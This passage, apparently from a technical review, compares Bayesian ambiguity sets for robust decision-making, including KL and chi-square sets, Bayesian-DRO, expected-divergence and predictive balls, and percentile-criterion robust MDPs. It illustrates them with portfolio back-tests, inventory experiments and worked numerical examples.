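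### Priors drawn at random

One hand-picked prior is a narrow test, so Gupta also draws priors at random. For each of seven strengths, he generates 100 priors, with means spread uniformly over all possible lists of 72 probabilities. A prior with a strength of 100 per cent is as concentrated as a uniform prior updated on 300 observations. He tests each prior on 1,000 data sets of 300 observations and records the average return and average risk. The table gives the results for the KL set at four of the strengths.

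| Strength of prior relative to data | Average monthly return | Average risk | Range of risk for the middle 80% of priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92% | 2.69% | 2.55–2.83% |
| 50% | 0.94% | 2.73% | 2.58–2.88% |
| 100% | 0.96% | 2.81% | 2.61–3.01% |
| 150% | 0.96% | 2.83% | 2.62–3.05% |

Gupta concludes that performance is still relatively good for most priors, and better than with the confidence-region versions. Those versions were easy to outperform, since with 300 observations they usually invested nothing.

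Stronger random priors go with higher returns because their larger pseudo-counts shrink the set. The radius falls by about 30 per cent from the weakest priors in the table to the strongest, so the investor takes more risk and earns slightly more.

Each risk figure is an average over 1,000 data sets, so a prior with an average risk of 3.01 per cent probably exceeds the cap in about half of its runs, far more than the 10 per cent the investor accepted. At a strength of 100 per cent or more, roughly one random prior in ten is this bad.

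Random priors are also less extreme than the hand-picked prior with a pseudo-count of 175. In a typical random draw, the most favoured of the 72 months has a prior mean of about 7 per cent, against 71 per cent for the hand-picked prior. The errors in random priors are scattered over good and bad months, so they partly cancel in any portfolio. Real experts are more likely to err in one direction, for example by treating a long boom as normal. Anyone testing her own set should therefore include priors that are wrong in the direction that would lose her the most money.

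### The back-test from 1998 to 2014

In all these simulations, the data came from the same list of scenarios that the model assumed, so the probabilities were unknown but no month could fall outside the list. Gupta's last experiment removes that guarantee. For every month from March 1998 to December 2014, he builds portfolios as if the previous 36 monthly returns were the only possible ones and were independent draws, with the cap now at 6 per cent. He then records what each portfolio would have earned in the following month. He accepts that the assumptions are probably false and regards the experiment as a strong test under a misspecified model.

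| Method | Average monthly return | Realised risk | Return per unit of risk | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL set | 0.41% | 5.95% | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| Chi-square set | 0.40% | 4.93% | 0.081 | 0.23 |
| KL, confidence region | −0.04% | 0.05% | negative | 0.03 |
| Chi-square, confidence region | −0.02% | 0.09% | negative | 0.06 |
| Sample average | 0.52% | 8.72% | 0.060 | 0.34 |
| Equal split | 0.59% | 7.94% | 0.074 | 0.03 |
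| Minimum variance | 0.77% | 10.85% | 0.071 | 0.19 |

Only the portfolios built with the near-optimal sets both earned a positive return and stayed under the cap, partly because they stayed out of the market for long stretches, notably between 2002 and 2005 and around 2010. This reduced their losses when prices fell, but also their gains in strong markets.

The advantage over simple diversification is less clear. An investor who had split three quarters of her money equally among the 12 funds and kept the rest in cash would have had the same realised risk as the KL portfolio and earned 0.44 per cent a month instead of 0.41, with hardly any trading. She could not have known in advance that three quarters was the right share, and the robust method is meant to choose that share. Still, the KL set seems to have helped mostly in deciding how much to invest, not which industries to pick.

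The minimum-variance portfolio had a higher realised standard deviation than the equal split, 5.65 per cent against 4.28 per cent. This is puzzling, and it makes that row a weak basis for any comparison.

One historical path is not enough to separate methods this close together. Realised risk is the average of about 20 bad months out of 202, so a slightly worse crash could have taken the KL portfolio's risk from 5.95 per cent to above 6. The standard error of its mean return is about 0.24 percentage points, twice the difference in mean return between it and the sample-average portfolio. The path is good evidence, however, that the confidence-region versions were unusable with 36 observations and that the sample-average portfolio took much more risk than the investor had allowed.

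In the back-test, the uniform prior also makes both near-optimal sets about 30 per cent narrower than the data alone would justify. Each of the 36 scenarios occurs once in the data, so the prior's 36 pseudo-counts double the apparent amount of data. Repeating the back-test with a weaker prior would be a useful extra check.

These tests cover a single application with some convenient features. The 12 funds tend to move together, with one common factor accounting for 63 per cent of their variation, and the investor has only 12 weights to choose. A retailer setting stock levels for hundreds of products would need to run her own simulations, because the optimisation would have many more ways to exploit estimation errors.

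### Comparisons by others

Gupta published his code, so his experiments are easy to rerun. But later comparisons test other posterior-based sets instead of replicating his results.

Chen and colleagues simulated 20 assets with equal means and standard deviations but differently skewed returns, and looked for the portfolio with the best bad-case return, measured at the 10 per cent level. With 500 observations of independent assets, their Bayesian set gave a bad-case return of −1.03 per cent on fresh data, against −1.13 per cent for a set from Bertsimas and colleagues. With 2,000 observations, the figures were −0.98 and −1.08 per cent. The Bayesian method assumed a parametric family that contained the true distribution, while the other method did not need one, so the gain may come from that assumption rather than from the prior.

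They also tested 14 large American stocks from March 2022 to January 2023. Their portfolios roughly broke even or gained up to 3 per cent, while the S&P 500 index lost 14 per cent. Ten months of one falling market is even weaker evidence than Gupta's back-test. The paper also reports positive Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by standard deviation) for portfolios that lost up to 22 per cent, but the ratios and the losses can hardly describe the same period.

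*Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* compares the Bayesian set with two frequentist sets on its heavy-tailed test data, which lie outside its model. With 50, 100 and 200 observations, the Bayesian set typically had the narrowest band of distributions. One of the frequentist sets was a chi-square set that treats every observation as its own scenario. Its squared radius is about 1.3 with 50 observations and still about 1.2 with 200, so almost any method that learns from data would produce a narrower band. A narrow band is an advantage only if it contains the truth, and the comparison does not measure how often the Bayesian band did.

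## Allowing for a wrong model family with divergence balls

Almost every posterior-based set so far contains only distributions from the model family, so it protects against wrong parameters but not against a wrong family. Shapiro and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, the posterior concentrates on the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, so more data makes the decision-maker more certain of a wrong model.

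One of their inventory tests illustrates this. True demand is normal with mean and standard deviation 10, cut off below zero, but the model is exponential. Each unit left over costs 3 and each unit short costs 8, which makes the best order 17.4 units. The closest exponential distribution has the same mean as the true one, 12.9, and its best order is 16.7. An owner who trusted the posterior would settle on 16.7 no matter how long she kept records. The KL divergence of the true distribution from that exponential is about 0.15, so a KL ball of that radius around the exponential would just contain the true distribution.

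### Working with the posterior alone

Bayesian risk optimisation, which Wu, Zhu and Zhou proposed in 2018, adds nothing to the family. Let Z(x) be the random cost of decision x. Each parameter θ implies an expected cost, and since θ is uncertain, so is that expected cost. The method applies a risk measure ρ to its posterior distribution and solves

min over x of ρ( E[Z(x) | θ] ).

If ρ is the mean, this is the expected cost under the posterior predictive. If ρ is the value at risk at level 1 − ε, it gives a cost limit that meets the posterior feasibility guarantee exactly, without an ambiguity set. However, the optimisation may not be convex. Conditional value at risk, which averages the expected cost over the worst share ε of the posterior, avoids this loss of convexity.

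Suppose a retailer models the weekly loss from a plan as normal, with an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation of 10. The loss averaged 100 over 20 weeks. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10/√20, or about 2.24. She can estimate her expected loss as 100 using the posterior mean, 102.9 using the posterior's 90 per cent value at risk, or 103.9 using the average over the worst tenth of the posterior.

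After 200 weeks with the same average loss, the last two figures would be 100.9 and 101.2. The margin shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which is what she wants if the model family is right. In the inventory test, where the family is wrong, the result would be the wrong order with no margin.

Shapiro and colleagues also consider putting a KL ball around the posterior itself. This guards against badly chosen weights on the parameters, for instance from a poor prior, but every data distribution it allows is still a mixture of members of the model family.

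### A ball around every model

Their main proposal, Bayesian-DRO, puts the ball around each model instead. Let P_θ be the distribution that the model assigns to θ, and let r be the radius. Bayesian-DRO solves

min over x of the posterior average of [ max of E_Q Z(x) over all Q with KL(Q, P_θ) ≤ r ].

When r = 0, the formulation reduces to the posterior average. The candidate Q is the first argument of the divergence, unlike in Gupta's KL set, so Q can give zero probability to outcomes that are possible under P_θ but cannot add new outcomes.

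The inner maximum runs over infinitely many distributions, but a duality argument turns it into a search for one positive number λ. For a fixed decision with cost Z:

1. If Q lies in the ball, λ(r − KL(Q, P_θ)) is at least zero. Adding it to E_Q Z therefore gives an upper bound, E_Q Z ≤ λr + E_Q Z − λ KL(Q, P_θ).
2. Let Q_λ be the distribution obtained by multiplying the density of P_θ by e^(Z/λ) and rescaling. Expanding the divergences gives E_Q Z − λ KL(Q, P_θ) = λ ln E[e^(Z/λ) | θ] − λ KL(Q, Q_λ).
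3. The last term is zero if Q = Q_λ and lowers the value otherwise. So λr + λ ln E[e^(Z/λ) | θ] is an upper bound for every Q in the ball.
4. The best choice of λ normally puts Q_λ exactly on the edge of the ball, where it attains the bound.

The worst-case expected cost is therefore

min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E[e^(Z/λ) | θ] }.

The worst-case distribution Q_λ multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its cost. Shapiro and colleagues assume that the expectation in the formula is finite for every λ. Their own tests use exponential demand, which violates this assumption because the expectation is infinite for small λ. The formula still works because the minimum occurs at a λ where the expectation is finite. Dellaporta and colleagues assume only that the expectation is finite for at least one λ.

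When r is small, the best λ is large, and a second-order expansion of the logarithm applies. If the cost has mean m and standard deviation s under P_θ, the quantity to minimise is approximately

λr + m + s²/(2λ).

The minimum is at λ = s/√(2r), and the worst-case cost is m + s√(2r).

This formula is exact for a normal loss. With r = 0.1, the retailer's worst case for a given θ is θ + 10√0.2, or θ + 4.47. Averaging over the posterior gives 104.47. For skewed costs, the formula underestimates the worst case. If the loss is exponential with a mean of 20, the formula gives 24.0 at r = 0.02, 28.9 at r = 0.1 and 40.0 at r = 0.5, while the exact values are 24.3, 30.3 and 47.2.

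Shapiro and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation of the cost. More precisely, the second term is the standard deviation of the cost within each model, averaged over the posterior. It does not include uncertainty about θ, so the retailer's margin of 4.47 would be the same after 20 weeks or 2,000.

### Two sets centred on the whole posterior

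Dellaporta and colleagues prefer to take the worst case once, over a single set. They propose two. The predictive ball contains every distribution Q with

KL(Q, P̄) ≤ r,

where P̄ is the posterior predictive, the average of P_θ over the posterior. The expected-divergence set averages the divergence instead of the distributions, and contains every Q for which

the posterior average of KL(Q, P_θ) ≤ r.

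The dual for the predictive ball is the same formula as before, with P̄ in place of P_θ:

min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_P̄[e^(Z/λ)] }.

This works for the retailer, because her predictive is normal with mean 100 and variance 100 + 5. But it fails if she also has to learn the standard deviation. With the usual conjugate prior, the predictive is a Student-t distribution, whose tails fall off as a power of the outcome, so the expectation of e^(Z/λ) is infinite for every λ. The dual is therefore infinite too.

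The problem is in the set as well as the formula. Suppose the Student-t distribution has ν degrees of freedom. Moving a small probability δ to a loss of K adds roughly δν ln K to the divergence and δK to the mean. K grows much faster than ln K, so a ball of any positive radius contains distributions with an arbitrarily high mean loss. An exponential model with a gamma prior has the same problem.

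Drawing M outcomes from the predictive distribution and centring the ball on them avoids this. The worst case is then finite, but it depends on the draws and has no finite limit as M grows. In the inventory tests with normal models and 20 observations, ν is about 22 for a single product, and the worst case grows far too slowly to notice at practical sample sizes.

The expected-divergence set avoids the problem for exponential families, which include the normal, exponential, gamma and Poisson distributions. Their log density has the form

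ln p(ξ | η) = ln h(ξ) + η·s(ξ) − A(η),

where the natural parameter η is a transformed version of θ, the vector s(ξ) summarises the data, and A(η) makes the density integrate to one. The parameter multiplies the data only through η·s(ξ), which is linear in η. Averaging over the posterior therefore replaces η by its posterior mean η̂ and A(η) by its posterior mean. The result is

average of KL(Q, P_η) = KL(Q, P_η̂) + G, with G = average of A(η) − A(η̂).

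G does not depend on Q, and it is never negative because A is convex. The set is thus an ordinary KL ball of radius r − G around P_η̂, which is itself a member of the family. With a conjugate prior, η̂ and G have explicit formulas. The dual is

min over λ > 0 of { λ(r − G) + λ ln E_η̂[e^(Z/λ)] }.

The centre is now normal instead of Student-t, so the expectation is finite for the piecewise-linear costs of inventory problems.

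If r is below G, the set is empty. In large samples, G is close to the number of parameters divided by 2N. With 20 observations and the priors in the paper's experiments, G is 0.024 for an exponential model and 0.047 for a normal model with unknown mean and variance. G can be much larger in high dimensions. A normal model of 28 stocks has 434 parameters, and with a year of weekly returns the smallest usable radius is far above the values that suit an inventory problem.

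Outside the exponential family, Dellaporta and colleagues give only an upper bound on the worst case. This bound matches a simplified form of Bayesian-DRO that Shapiro and colleagues had already noted. The simplified form uses a single λ for all parameters, which makes it easier to compute, and it never gives a lower value than full Bayesian-DRO.

In the retailer's example, with a known standard deviation, G is 1/(2N). The table gives the expected loss she would plan for at a radius of 0.1.

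| Method | 20 weeks | 200 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 90 per cent value at risk | 102.87 | 100.91 |
| Average over the worst tenth of the posterior | 103.92 | 101.24 |
| Expected-divergence set | 103.87 | 104.42 |
| Bayesian-DRO | 104.47 | 104.47 |
| Predictive ball | 104.58 | 104.48 |

The ball methods keep a margin of about 4.5 no matter how much data there is. With the expected-divergence set, decisions become more cautious as data accumulates, because parameter uncertainty takes up less of the fixed radius. Fixing r − G instead of r keeps the allowance for a wrong family steady.

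### The dispute over averaging

Dellaporta and colleagues object that Bayesian-DRO has a separate worst-case distribution for each θ rather than a single one. A decision-maker who wants to know what she is protecting against therefore gets a collection of distributions. They also argue that averaging these distributions need not give one that reproduces the objective being minimised.

For a fixed decision, however, such a distribution exists. Expected cost is linear in the distribution, so mixing the worst-case distributions of all the balls with posterior weights gives a distribution whose expected cost equals the Bayesian-DRO value. The retailer's mixture is normal with mean 104.47 and variance 105. Bayesian-DRO is an ordinary worst-case problem over all posterior-weighted mixtures that take one distribution from each ball.

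The objection still has some practical force, because that set has no simple description. Checking whether a distribution belongs to it requires finding a way to split the distribution among the balls, while checking membership in either of the other two sets requires computing only one divergence or one average.

Shapiro and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that an ordinary ambiguity set treats every parameter the same, whereas Bayesian-DRO gives each one a weight that reflects how well it fits the data. An implausible θ then has little influence, even if its worst case is terrible. This is a good argument against a credible region that treats all its members alike, but it is weaker against the two sets of Dellaporta and colleagues, which also use the posterior weights.

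*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (October 2026) raises a second objection. It proves that, among posteriors with the same predictive, Bayesian-DRO gives the more dispersed one a lower or equal worst-case cost. If the retailer knew that her losses were normal with mean 100 and variance 105, her worst case would be 104.58. Her actual predictive is identical, but part of its spread comes from not knowing the mean, so Bayesian-DRO gives 104.47. The paper calls this ambiguity-seeking.

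The difference is tiny here, but the incentive it creates could matter. The paper considers a bank that calculates its capital requirement by averaging expected shortfall (another name for conditional value at risk) over its possible models. The bank could lower the requirement by claiming to be more uncertain about which model is right.

The same complaint applies to the expected-divergence set at a fixed radius. In the retailer's case, its value falls to 103.87, a stronger response than Bayesian-DRO's. Neither method's value can exceed that of the predictive ball, because at the same radius the predictive ball contains every distribution that either method allows.

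### Setting the radius

These radii can't be chosen by posterior probability, as the sizes of the earlier sets were. The posterior puts weight only on models in the family, so it doesn't measure how far outside the family the truth lies. The user has to estimate that distance or choose the radius by how it performs.

For Bayesian-DRO, Shapiro and colleagues test three rules, each of which gives every θ its own radius.

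The full-distance rule sets the radius to the divergence of the true distribution from P_θ. Every ball then contains the true distribution, so the averaged worst case is an upper bound on the true expected cost of any decision. In practice the radius has to be estimated from the observed data, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. The estimate can be poor even in one dimension. With 20 observations and a correct exponential model, the estimated radius averaged 0.18, while the true divergence would average about 0.05.

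The half-distance rule divides this radius by two, but its justification contains a slip. The argument starts from the bound

true expected cost ≤ m + s√D,

where D is the chi-square distance between the truth and the model. Comparing this with m + s√(2r) suggests r = D/2. The authors then treat D as roughly equal to the KL divergence when the two distributions are close, which would make half the KL divergence enough. For close distributions, though, the KL divergence is itself about D/2, so the bound calls for the full distance. Halving may still be a sensible rule of thumb for a particular cost.

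The matching-decision rule picks the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution under which the best decision for the true distribution is optimal. That decision is unknown, so the rule uses the best decision for the observed data instead. The resulting radius is usually much smaller, but it gives no upper bound on the cost because the ball need not contain the true distribution.

For the expected-divergence set, the smallest radius that includes the true distribution P* is KL(P*, P_η̂) + G. If the model is correct, this radius has a closed form that depends on the true parameter, which the user must estimate. (The paper's appendix subtracts G in the formula for exponential demand, but it should be added.) The same radius is large enough for the predictive ball. At this radius or above, the worst-case expected cost of every decision is an upper bound on its true expected cost,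 but nobody can verify from the data that the chosen radius is large enough.

Dellaporta and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation. They divide 100 observations into ten parts, fit on nine and test on the tenth, and then pick the radius with the lowest average cost, the lowest variance, or the best compromise between the two. This gives a fair estimate of how each radius would perform on similar data, but no guarantee.

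### Inventory experiments

Shapiro and colleagues tested their method on the inventory problem with costs of 3 and 8. They drew 200 data sets for each setting and calculated the mean and variance of the cost under the true distribution. The table shows the results with 20 observations. The fitted model is always exponential, while the true demand follows the truncated normal distribution in the wrong-model columns and an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 in the correct-model columns.

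| Method | Wrong model: mean cost | Wrong model: variance | Correct model: mean cost | Correct model: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 32.2 | 833 | 80.2 | 10,774 |
| Observed frequencies | 32.2 | 754 | 80.7 | 10,570 |
| Bayesian-DRO, matching decision | 33.2 | 601 | 80.2 | 8,969 |
| Bayesian-DRO, half distance | 36.2 | 485 | 82.7 | 8,068 |
| Bayesian-DRO, full distance | 38.6 | 479 | 86.2 | 7,470 |
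| Truth known | 31.0 | 641 | 77.7 | 9,761 |

The matching-decision rule did best overall. With the correct model, it cut the variance by 17 per cent compared with the posterior average, without lowering the mean. With the wrong model, it cut the variance by 28 per cent and raised the mean by 3 per cent. Its average radius with the wrong model was only 0.03, far below the 0.15 that a ball around even the closest exponential needs to contain the true distribution. Making the balls large enough to contain the true distribution lost more than it gained, at least on mean and variance.

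Part of the drop in variance comes from ordering more, which makes costs steadier because a unit short costs more than a unit left over. With the wrong model, the average order rose from 16.2 under the posterior average to 24.4 under the full-distance rule, well past the best order of 17.4. This part of the drop has little to do with uncertainty about the model, since someone who knew the true distribution could also lower the variance by ordering more.

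Other tests gave similar trade-offs. With three products, ten observations and a wrong model, the matching-decision rule reduced the variance from 10,031 to 5,845 and raised the mean cost from 184 to 198. In another test, where demand took 15 possible values and a fifth of the data came from an arbitrary distribution, 50 observations were enough to reduce the variance from 568 to 322 with little change in the mean. The loss in the mean was larger in a simulated choice among five assets, also with 50 observations. The variance fell from 0.62 to 0.27, but the mean return fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

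Bayesian-DRO usually gave a better combination of mean and variance than a KL ball around the observed data, which cannot include demands that have not yet occurred. Compared with a Wasserstein ball around the data (using squared distances), it did better when the exponential model was correct but worse when that model was wrong, even though its purpose is to protect against a wrong model.

Dellaporta and colleagues repeated the inventory problem with 20 observations and 500 data sets per setting, testing each decision on 50 new observations. They tried 24 radii from 0.001 to 1 and limited each method to 25, 100 or 900 simulated outcomes. Bayesian-DRO must divide this total between draws of θ and draws of demand for each θ, while their methods need only draws of demand.

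For five products with a correct normal model, both of their sets beat Bayesian-DRO. For every Bayesian-DRO radius, each set had a radius that gave a lower mean and a lower variance. For one product with exponential demand, the sets did better only with 25 or 100 simulated outcomes and a Bayesian-DRO radius of at least 0.5. With a normal model fitted to truncated normal demand, the expected-divergence set did best with 25 or 100 simulated outcomes, but all three methods performed about equally well with 900. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from more efficient simulation rather than a better kind of protection.

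The two new methods ran faster than Bayesian-DRO. With 900 outcomes and exponential demand, they took about 0.42 seconds and Bayesian-DRO took about 0.72. For five products, the times were roughly 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. A user who can accept those times loses little by choosing Bayesian-DRO for a small inventory problem.

None of the three methods performed well on contaminated data. In one test, 80 per cent of demand came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 and the rest clustered tightly around 100. Larger radii raised the mean cost quickly and hardly reduced the variance. The posterior had already moved towards the outliers, so a larger ball made the decision more conservative without correcting the ball's poor centre. Dellaporta and colleagues recommend a very small radius in such cases, and have since developed a kernel-based version that is meant to be robust to outliers.

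### The portfolio experiment

The same paper tests the methods on 1,363 weeks of returns for 28 Dow Jones stocks. Each portfolio is built from 52 weeks of data and tested on the next 12. The window then moves forward by 12 weeks, which gives 109 tests. The model is normal with unknown means and covariances.

The expected-divergence set and Bayesian-DRO had similar combinations of mean and variance on new data, and both did better than the predictive ball. All three earned more in total than the index and a standard mean–variance portfolio. The paper's table lists average solving times of 0.01 seconds for the expected-divergence set, 1.34 for the predictive ball and 4.47 for Bayesian-DRO, but its text gives 0.012, 0.213 and 3.381 seconds. Either way, the expected-divergence set was hundreds of times faster than Bayesian-DRO.

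The formulas explain why those two performed alike. For a portfolio with weights x, the expected-divergence set leads to minimising

−μ̂·x + √(2(r − G)) √(xᵀΣ̂x),

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated means and covariances. Bayesian-DRO minimises

−μ̂·x + √(2r) × the posterior average of √(xᵀΣx).

The posterior for Σ is an inverse-Wishart distribution, so xᵀΣx equals xᵀΣ̂x times a random factor with the same distribution for every portfolio. The posterior average of √(xᵀΣx) is therefore a constant times √(xᵀΣ̂x), and the two problems are equivalent after adjusting the radius. The experiment estimated this average from 900 simulated covariance matrices. Calculating the constant once would make Bayesian-DRO just as fast to solve, so the difference in speed is weak evidence about the methods in this case.

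### Deriving the set from an attitude to ambiguity

All these methods use one number, r, for two different worries: that θ is uncertain, and that the family is wrong. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* separates them. It starts from the posterior and a measure of how strongly the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity, and asks the resulting set to satisfy four conditions:

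- If the posterior is certain of one distribution, the set contains only that distribution.
- If the decision-maker is neutral about ambiguity, the set contains only the posterior predictive.
- Greater aversion to ambiguity never makes the set smaller.
- A more dispersed posterior, in a sense that keeps the predictive fixed, never makes it smaller either.

KL balls of positive radius fail the first condition because they keep their size even when the posterior has concentrated on one model. They do so by design, to allow for a wrong model family.

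The paper builds a suitable set by reweighting the posterior. In the simplest version, the decision-maker picks a number β between 0 and 1 and considers every reweighting that multiplies the probability of any group of parameter values by at most 1/(1 − β). The ambiguity set consists of the predictive distributions of these reweighted posteriors. At β = 0 no reweighting is allowed, so the set contains only the original predictive distribution.

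The worst-case expected cost over this set is the average expected cost over the worst 1 − β share of the posterior. Bayesian risk optimisation with conditional value at risk gives the same answer. For a list of scenarios, the set is the same as the one built earlier from posterior draws with capped weights. With β = 0.9, it therefore has the posterior feasibility guarantee at ε = 0.1 for concave constraints, although the paper derives the set from attitudes rather than coverage.

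With two possible outcomes, the only unknown is the probability p of the first. The ambiguity set runs from the average of p over the lowest share 1 − β of the posterior to its average over the highest share 1 − β. The standard credible interval with probability β instead cuts off a share (1 − β)/2 at each end. Under a uniform prior the two coincide, and with β = 0.6 both run from 0.2 to 0.8.

They start to differ once data arrive, though only slightly in the paper's simulation, where the true p is 0.6. The differences are also small for the shop's posterior for running out with an order of 15, a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 9. At β = 0.6, the credible interval runs from 0.198 to 0.412 and the ambiguity set from 0.190 to 0.430. The ambiguity set holds about 65 per cent of the posterior instead of 60, because its ends depend on how far the tails extend as well as how much probability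 they contain.

The paper also applies the set to a choice between two assets with the same predictive distribution. The distribution of one is fully known, while the mean return of the other is uncertain. An investor who minimises expected shortfall splits her money equally if she is neutral, but moves steadily towards the known asset as β rises, although the two assets are indistinguishable from the predictive distribution alone.

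To allow for a wrong model family, the decision-maker then draws a KL ball of radius r around every distribution in the set and takes the worst case over all the balls. For the retailer with 20 weeks of data, β = 0.9 and r = 0.1 give a worst-case loss of about 108.4. About 3.9 of the margin covers uncertainty about the mean, and the other 4.5 covers the chance that her losses are not normal. More data would shrink only the first part.

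The paper proves that if r is at least the divergence of the truth from the closest model, the worst case does not understate the true value in the limit. The result holds for bounded costs and for many risk measures besides the mean. An analogous limit holds for Bayesian-DRO, but with limited data that method makes no extra allowance for uncertainty about θ. The paper gives no rule for choosing r. In the inventory test 0.15 was enough, but a user could not have known this without knowing the true distribution.

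## Sizing sets for decisions over time

A retailer whose stock keeps from week to week has a harder problem than the shop with its perishable product, because this week's order affects next week's starting stock. She needs a rule for every situation she might reach, and each situation has its own uncertain probabilities. The method must then build many ambiguity sets from one posterior, and the total caution depends on how it combines them.

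### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in a state s, here the stock on hand. The decision-maker takes an action a, here an order, and earns a reward r(s, a). The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its return is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1.

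If she knows the transition probabilities, she can find the best policy by dynamic programming. The value v(s) is the best return she can get from state s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

She can start from any guess for v and apply the right side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the true values.

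The robust version has an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action. An imagined adversary picks the worst distribution from it, and the equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ p·v ],

where p·v is short for the sum over next states. Repeated application still converges, provided that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Sets with this property are called rectangular, and without it the robust problem is intractable in general.

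Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically strong. In the retailer's problem, one demand distribution determines all the transitions, but a rectangular adversary can choose high demand whenever the retailer's stock is low and low demand whenever it is high, which no single distribution could produce.

### The percentile criterion

Ideally, the retailer would choose the policy with the best return that she can promise at her tolerance ε. Let ρ(π, P) be the return of policy π under transition probabilities P. The percentile criterion looks for the policy π with the largest y such that

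Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y | S ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where S is again the data. This is the posterior feasibility guarantee for a promise that the return will be at least y. Delage and Mannor showed in 2010 that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method for large cases.

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual recursion fails. They prove under mild conditions that, among objectives that depend only on the posterior distribution of the return, dynamic programming works only for the worst case, the best case and the average.

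Putting average probabilities into the Bellman equation can misstate even the average return if the unknown probabilities stay fixed over time. In one of their examples, a process earns 1 per step until it stops, and its probability of continuing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, using the average probability of 0.5 gives a value of 1.82. The true average return is 2.56, because a high probability of continuing raises the return at every later step.

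Robust Markov decision processes can avoid this difficulty. If the sets simultaneously contain the true distributions for all states and actions with posterior probability 1 − ε, the robust return is a valid guarantee y, though usually not the highest one. The simplest way to meet this condition is to divide ε equally among the state–action pairs and build a credible region for each.

Dividing the tolerance among state-action pairs makes every region larger. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 pairs, so a total tolerance of 0.1 leaves 0.001 for each. If every pair can lead to any of the 20 states, the chi-square quantile for an elliptical region rises from 27.2 to 43.8, which increases the radius by 27 per cent. Estimating such a region also takes many posterior draws, since only one draw in a thousand should fall outside it.

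Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, call this construction impractical for large numbers of states and actions. A more exact probability calculation would hardly help. If the posteriors for the 100 pairs are independent, it raises the tolerance per pair only from 0.001 to 0.00105. Doing much better requires dropping the condition that every set contain the truth.

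### Fitting the sets to the value functions

Petrik and Russell drop that requirement. In their proof that the robust return is a valid promise, they need only one inequality for each pair:

min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of p·v ≤ p*·v,

where p* is the true distribution and v is the value function of the robust policy. A credible region ensures this inequality for every conceivable v and every policy, but the retailer will use one policy, with one value function.

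Suppose for a moment that v is known. Let g be the level that p*·v reaches or exceeds with the required posterior probability. The inequality then holds with that probability exactly when the set contains at least one distribution with p·v ≤ g. A single distribution would do. The difficulty is that v depends on the sets, which in turn should depend on v. The algorithm handles this circularity by trial and error:

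1. Start a list with one value function, for instance the one that is optimal under the posterior mean.
2. For each pair and each value function on the list, sort the posterior draws by p·v and read off the level g, using the pair's share of ε.
3. For each pair, find the smallest ball that contains, for every v on the list, some distribution with p·v ≤ g. The centre is free to move, and a linear program finds both the centre and the radius.
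4. Solve the robust problem with these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
5. Check whether every ball also meets the condition for the new value function. If so, stop. If not, add the new value function to the list and return to step 2.

The shop's posterior, Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), shows how the balls grow. In this example, its three outcomes are the next states A, B and C, and the pair's tolerance is 0.1. If only A has value, v is (1, 0, 0), and the set must contain a distribution that gives A a probability of at most 0.154. If the list also includes a value function under which only C has value, the set must also contain a distribution that gives C a probability of at most 0.288. The distribution (0.154, 0.558, 0.288) meets both conditions, so the ball is still a single point.

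A third value function, for which only B matters, adds a limit of 0.096 on B. The three limits add up to only 0.54, so no distribution can meet them all. The smallest ball that touches all three has a radius of about 0.31, measured by the sum of absolute differences, compared with about 0.5 for the credible region.

The algorithm may never stop. Petrik and Russell suggest halting it after a fixed number of rounds and using credible regions for the pairs that still fail the check. This switch changes the value function again, so one would have to recheck the remaining pairs before relying on the guarantee.

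### Tests of the fitted sets

In the one-step simulation, the guaranteed value exceeded the true value in about 5 per cent of runs with the fitted sets, as intended, and in none with 95 per cent credible regions. This result confirms the calculation but does not test the prior, because a fitted set that covers only one value function reduces to the posterior quantile, and the simulation drew its true distributions from the prior.

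The first of two full problems was RiverSwim, a standard benchmark in which a swimmer tries to move upstream against a current. With a uniform prior, credible regions gave only slightly better promises than frequentist sets, and the fitted sets clearly improved on both. The second problem was controlling a growing population, with 20 states, two actions and an informative prior. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that fitting cut the gap between the promise and the best possible return by almost half in a similar population problem.

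But in the full problems, the guarantees from both the credible regions and the fitted sets held in every run. Both methods were still too cautious, since a well-calibrated method would have failed in about 5 or 10 per cent of runs, depending on the chosen level. The 2018 paper attributes this caution to dividing ε among the pairs, approximating the sets by balls, and rectangularity.

A simple case separates some of these effects. Suppose the retailer sells a perishable product on ten public holidays, each with its own demand distribution over 20 scenarios and its own records. Her orders are fixed, there is no discounting, and her posterior standard deviation for each holiday's expected profit is 1. The errors are independent, so the standard deviation for the total is √10, or about 3.2. The table shows how far below the estimated total her promise must be at ε = 0.1, using the normal approximation.

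| How she sets the margin | Margin on the total |
|---|---|
| Quantile of the total profit | 4.1 |
| Quantile for each holiday, each at 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Quantile for each holiday, each at 0.01 | 23.3 |
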